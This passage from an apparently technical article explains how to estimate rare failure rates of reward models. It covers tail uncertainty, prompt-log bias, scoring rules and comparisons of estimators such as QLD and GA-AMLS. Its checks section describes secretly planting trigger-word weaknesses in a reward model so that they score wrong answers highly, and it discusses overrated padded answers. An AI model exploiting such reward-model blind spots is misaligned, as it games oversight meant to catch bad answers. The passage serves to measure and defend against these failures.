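The idea of measuring a larger set that is certain to contain the failures still applies to reward models. Every overrated bad answer scores above the reward threshold, so the share of responses above the threshold is an upper bound on the failure rate, and plain counting can measure that share without any verdicts. In the earlier example, this bound is one in 100, while the true rate is one in a million. Tightening the bound requires a second condition that every failure must satisfy. Being flagged by a classifier trained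 to recognise bad answers would not qualify, since the classifier may miss some.

### When the reference distribution comes from data

So far we have assumed that the reference distribution is known exactly. Engineers usually fit it to data, which are least informative about the extremes. In *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang, Lam and Liu (2024) study failures in which a sum of independent inputs exceeds a high level. They find that how much uncertainty about the extremes matters depends on how the inputs' tails behave.

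A system that fails when the sum of ten independent standard normal inputs exceeds 15 will fail about once in a million times, typically because all ten inputs are moderately high, at around 1.5 each. The largest value in a sample of 1,000 is usually about 3.2, and cutting each input's distribution off there lowers the failure probability by about a third.

Suppose ten inputs each exceed x with probability 1/x³. Their sum exceeds 230 with probability of about one in a million, nearly always because one input is above 200. The largest value in a sample of 1,000 is usually about 11. If the distribution is cut off at 11, the sum can't exceed 110, so the estimated probability is zero. Huang and colleagues prove that for power-law tails like this one, cutting off the distribution too early removes almost all of the probability being estimated. For light tails, a cut-off that grows with the logarithm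 of the number of inputs is enough to avoid this.

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, is unreliable here because no resample can contain a value larger than the largest in the original data. Huang and colleagues found that with heavy tails it greatly understates the uncertainty, even when the number of observations approaches one divided by the failure probability. Fitting a curve from extreme value theory to the tail helps somewhat but can add its own bias. Estimates of how heavy the tail is did identify the cases that needed more data.

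A log of user prompts poses a similar problem, because using it to estimate the failure rate assigns zero probability to every prompt missing from it. Suppose one prompt in a million always leads to a misjudgement, and every other prompt does so once in a billion responses. The overall failure rate is about one in a million. A log of 100,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of the bad ones, in which case the estimate would be one in a billion, a thousand times too low. Better sampling of responses would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. If the log contained one bad prompt, the estimate would be ten times too high.

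If every prompt instead led to a misjudgement once in a million responses, a small log would be enough. Real prompts may be closer to the first case. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues described earlier, a single rewording made a harmful answer about two million times as likely. An estimate from a log is therefore best described as the failure rate on the logged prompts. Even if a log of 100,000 prompts contains no bad ones, by the rule of three we can't exclude a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 over all traffic.

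### Scoring estimates against known probabilities

Researchers can measure these hidden errors only on problems where they know the true probability p. The choice of score then affects which method looks best. The table compares four scores for an estimate p̂; lower is better.

| Estimate | Relative squared error | Itakura–Saito loss | Shifted-power loss, α = 1.5 | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
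| Zero | 1 | Infinite | About 100 if p is 1 in 100 million | Infinite |
| A tenth of p | 0.81 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Half of p | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Ten times p | 81 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1 |

The relative squared error, (p̂/p − 1)², is a poor guide because it can't exceed 1 for an underestimate, however low the estimate is. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a token with a probability of about one in ten billion had the worst estimates of any token they plotted, nearly all of them too low, yet it showed the largest improvement over plain counting by this measure. Averaging this error over repeated runs is also unreliable. In the example with padded answers, the true mean is about 1,000, but the average of 100 runs would be 0.25 about 98% of the time.

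Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, p/p̂ − log(p/p̂) − 1. It depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate p̂, so an error by a given factor counts as much for a very rare event as for a common one. It is also a proper scoring rule, so someone unsure of the true probability gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of their beliefs about it. The loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, which many of their methods often returned, so they applied the fitted correction described earlier, which raises zeros to a small positive number.

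*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* replaces it with a shifted-power loss:

p^(α − 2 − γ) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gives about the same loss as one ten times too high, and a larger α penalises underestimates more. The formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss when α = 2 and both ε and γ are zero. A positive γ puts extra weight on the rarest events.

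The paper used this loss to compare the two importance-sampling methods with the two that work on activations, QLD and GA-AMLS. These are the average losses with γ = 0:

| Model | α | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
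| 2 layers | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

GA-AMLS has the lower loss at α = 1.5, although the two-layer result is nearly a tie, while QLD is far ahead at α = 2. QLD tends to overestimate, which helps when underestimates are penalized heavily. The importance-sampling methods come last in both halves of the table because many of their estimates are zero. Wu and Hilton had ranked them above QLD after applying the correction that removes the zeros. The later paper also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results.

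Some of the true probabilities are only rough estimates, for the reasons given in the section on plain counting. Without the targets that had the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5 and γ = 0, but it stayed ahead when γ gave the rarest events more weight.

Yang and colleagues score a method by its quantile log error, the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(p̂/p)| over repeated runs. A value of 1 means 95% of runs come within a factor of ten of the truth. The proposal that missed the padded answers would score an excellent 0.30. A proposal that missed 99% of the failures would score 2, though its reported error could be the same 3%.

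### Checks for a reward model

Nobody knows the true tail failure rate of a real reward model, so an investigator needs other ways to test an estimate.

One way to check an estimate is to plant failures of known frequency. A colleague could secretly alter the reward model to give a high score to any response containing a certain rare word, chosen because it makes the answer plainly wrong. Yang and colleagues' method of adding up next-token probabilities would measure how often the policy writes the word, even if it does so only a few times in a billion. If the planted failures have a total rate of one in a million, the estimate should rise by about that much. If the estimation method finds all of 20 planted weaknesses, the investigator can be 95% confident that it would find at least 86% of weaknesses chosen in the same way.

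Natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones. For example, a search guided by disagreement with a second reward model would easily find a weakness planted in only the first model, but could miss one that both models share. The colleague who plants the weaknesses should therefore put some in both models, to test whether the method can find shared mistakes.

Another check is to compare methods that have different weaknesses, such as importance sampling with a steered policy and weighted ensemble sampling. Disagreement is more informative than agreement. An importance-sampling estimate is rarely far above the true rate, so if two such estimates differ widely, the higher one is usually closer to the truth. Agreement may only mean that both methods missed the same failures, and agreement between repeated runs of one method is even weaker evidence. In the car-following test, the single-proposal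 cross-entropy method and splitting both gave stable results, and Arief and colleagues' only reason for concluding that both were too low was that two other methods gave higher estimates.

The investigator can also estimate how many kinds of failure exist by comparing the kinds each method finds, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one method finds ten kinds, the other finds eight, and four are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8/4 = 20 kinds, six of which neither method has found. This assumes that the methods find failures independently. If they tend to miss the same kinds, the true number is higher.

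A third check is to lower the reward threshold until failures are common enough to count. At a rate of one in 1,000, counting to within 10% takes about 100,000 verdicts, and the rare-event method should give the same answer. This can expose mistakes in the weights, poorly mixing Markov chains and badly chosen settings. It can't show that the method still works at higher thresholds, where a different kind of failure may be the most common. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.7, padded answers cause one failure in 1,000 responses and flawed proofs cause one in 100,000. At 0.9, padded answers cause one in ten million and flawed proofs one in a million. A method that misses the flawed proofs gives an estimate that is only 1% too low at 0.7, within the count's 10% error, but too low by a factor of 11 at 0.9.

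GA-AMLS has a similar limit. Its developers chose its tail formula using tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which are common enough to measure by counting, yet that choice produced a severe underestimate in the hexadecimal test described earlier. The paper presents its estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than a safety guarantee.

For very short answers, the investigator can avoid sampling. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian and colleagues (2025) scored every possible single-token response with reward models. To get a failure rate from such scores, the investigator would add up the policy's probabilities for the tokens that the reward model misjudges. A single run of the policy gives all of these probabilities. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, judging every answer to one prompt at one cent each would cost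 about $500, or less if the judge skips answers below the reward threshold.

The result has no sampling error, even if the failure rate is one in a billion, so it gives a true value for testing any of the sampling methods. But it covers only one prompt and one-token answers. There are about 2.5 billion two-token answers and 127 trillion three-token answers, so exact enumeration can't measure failures such as the flawed proof, which depend on how the parts of a long answer fit together.
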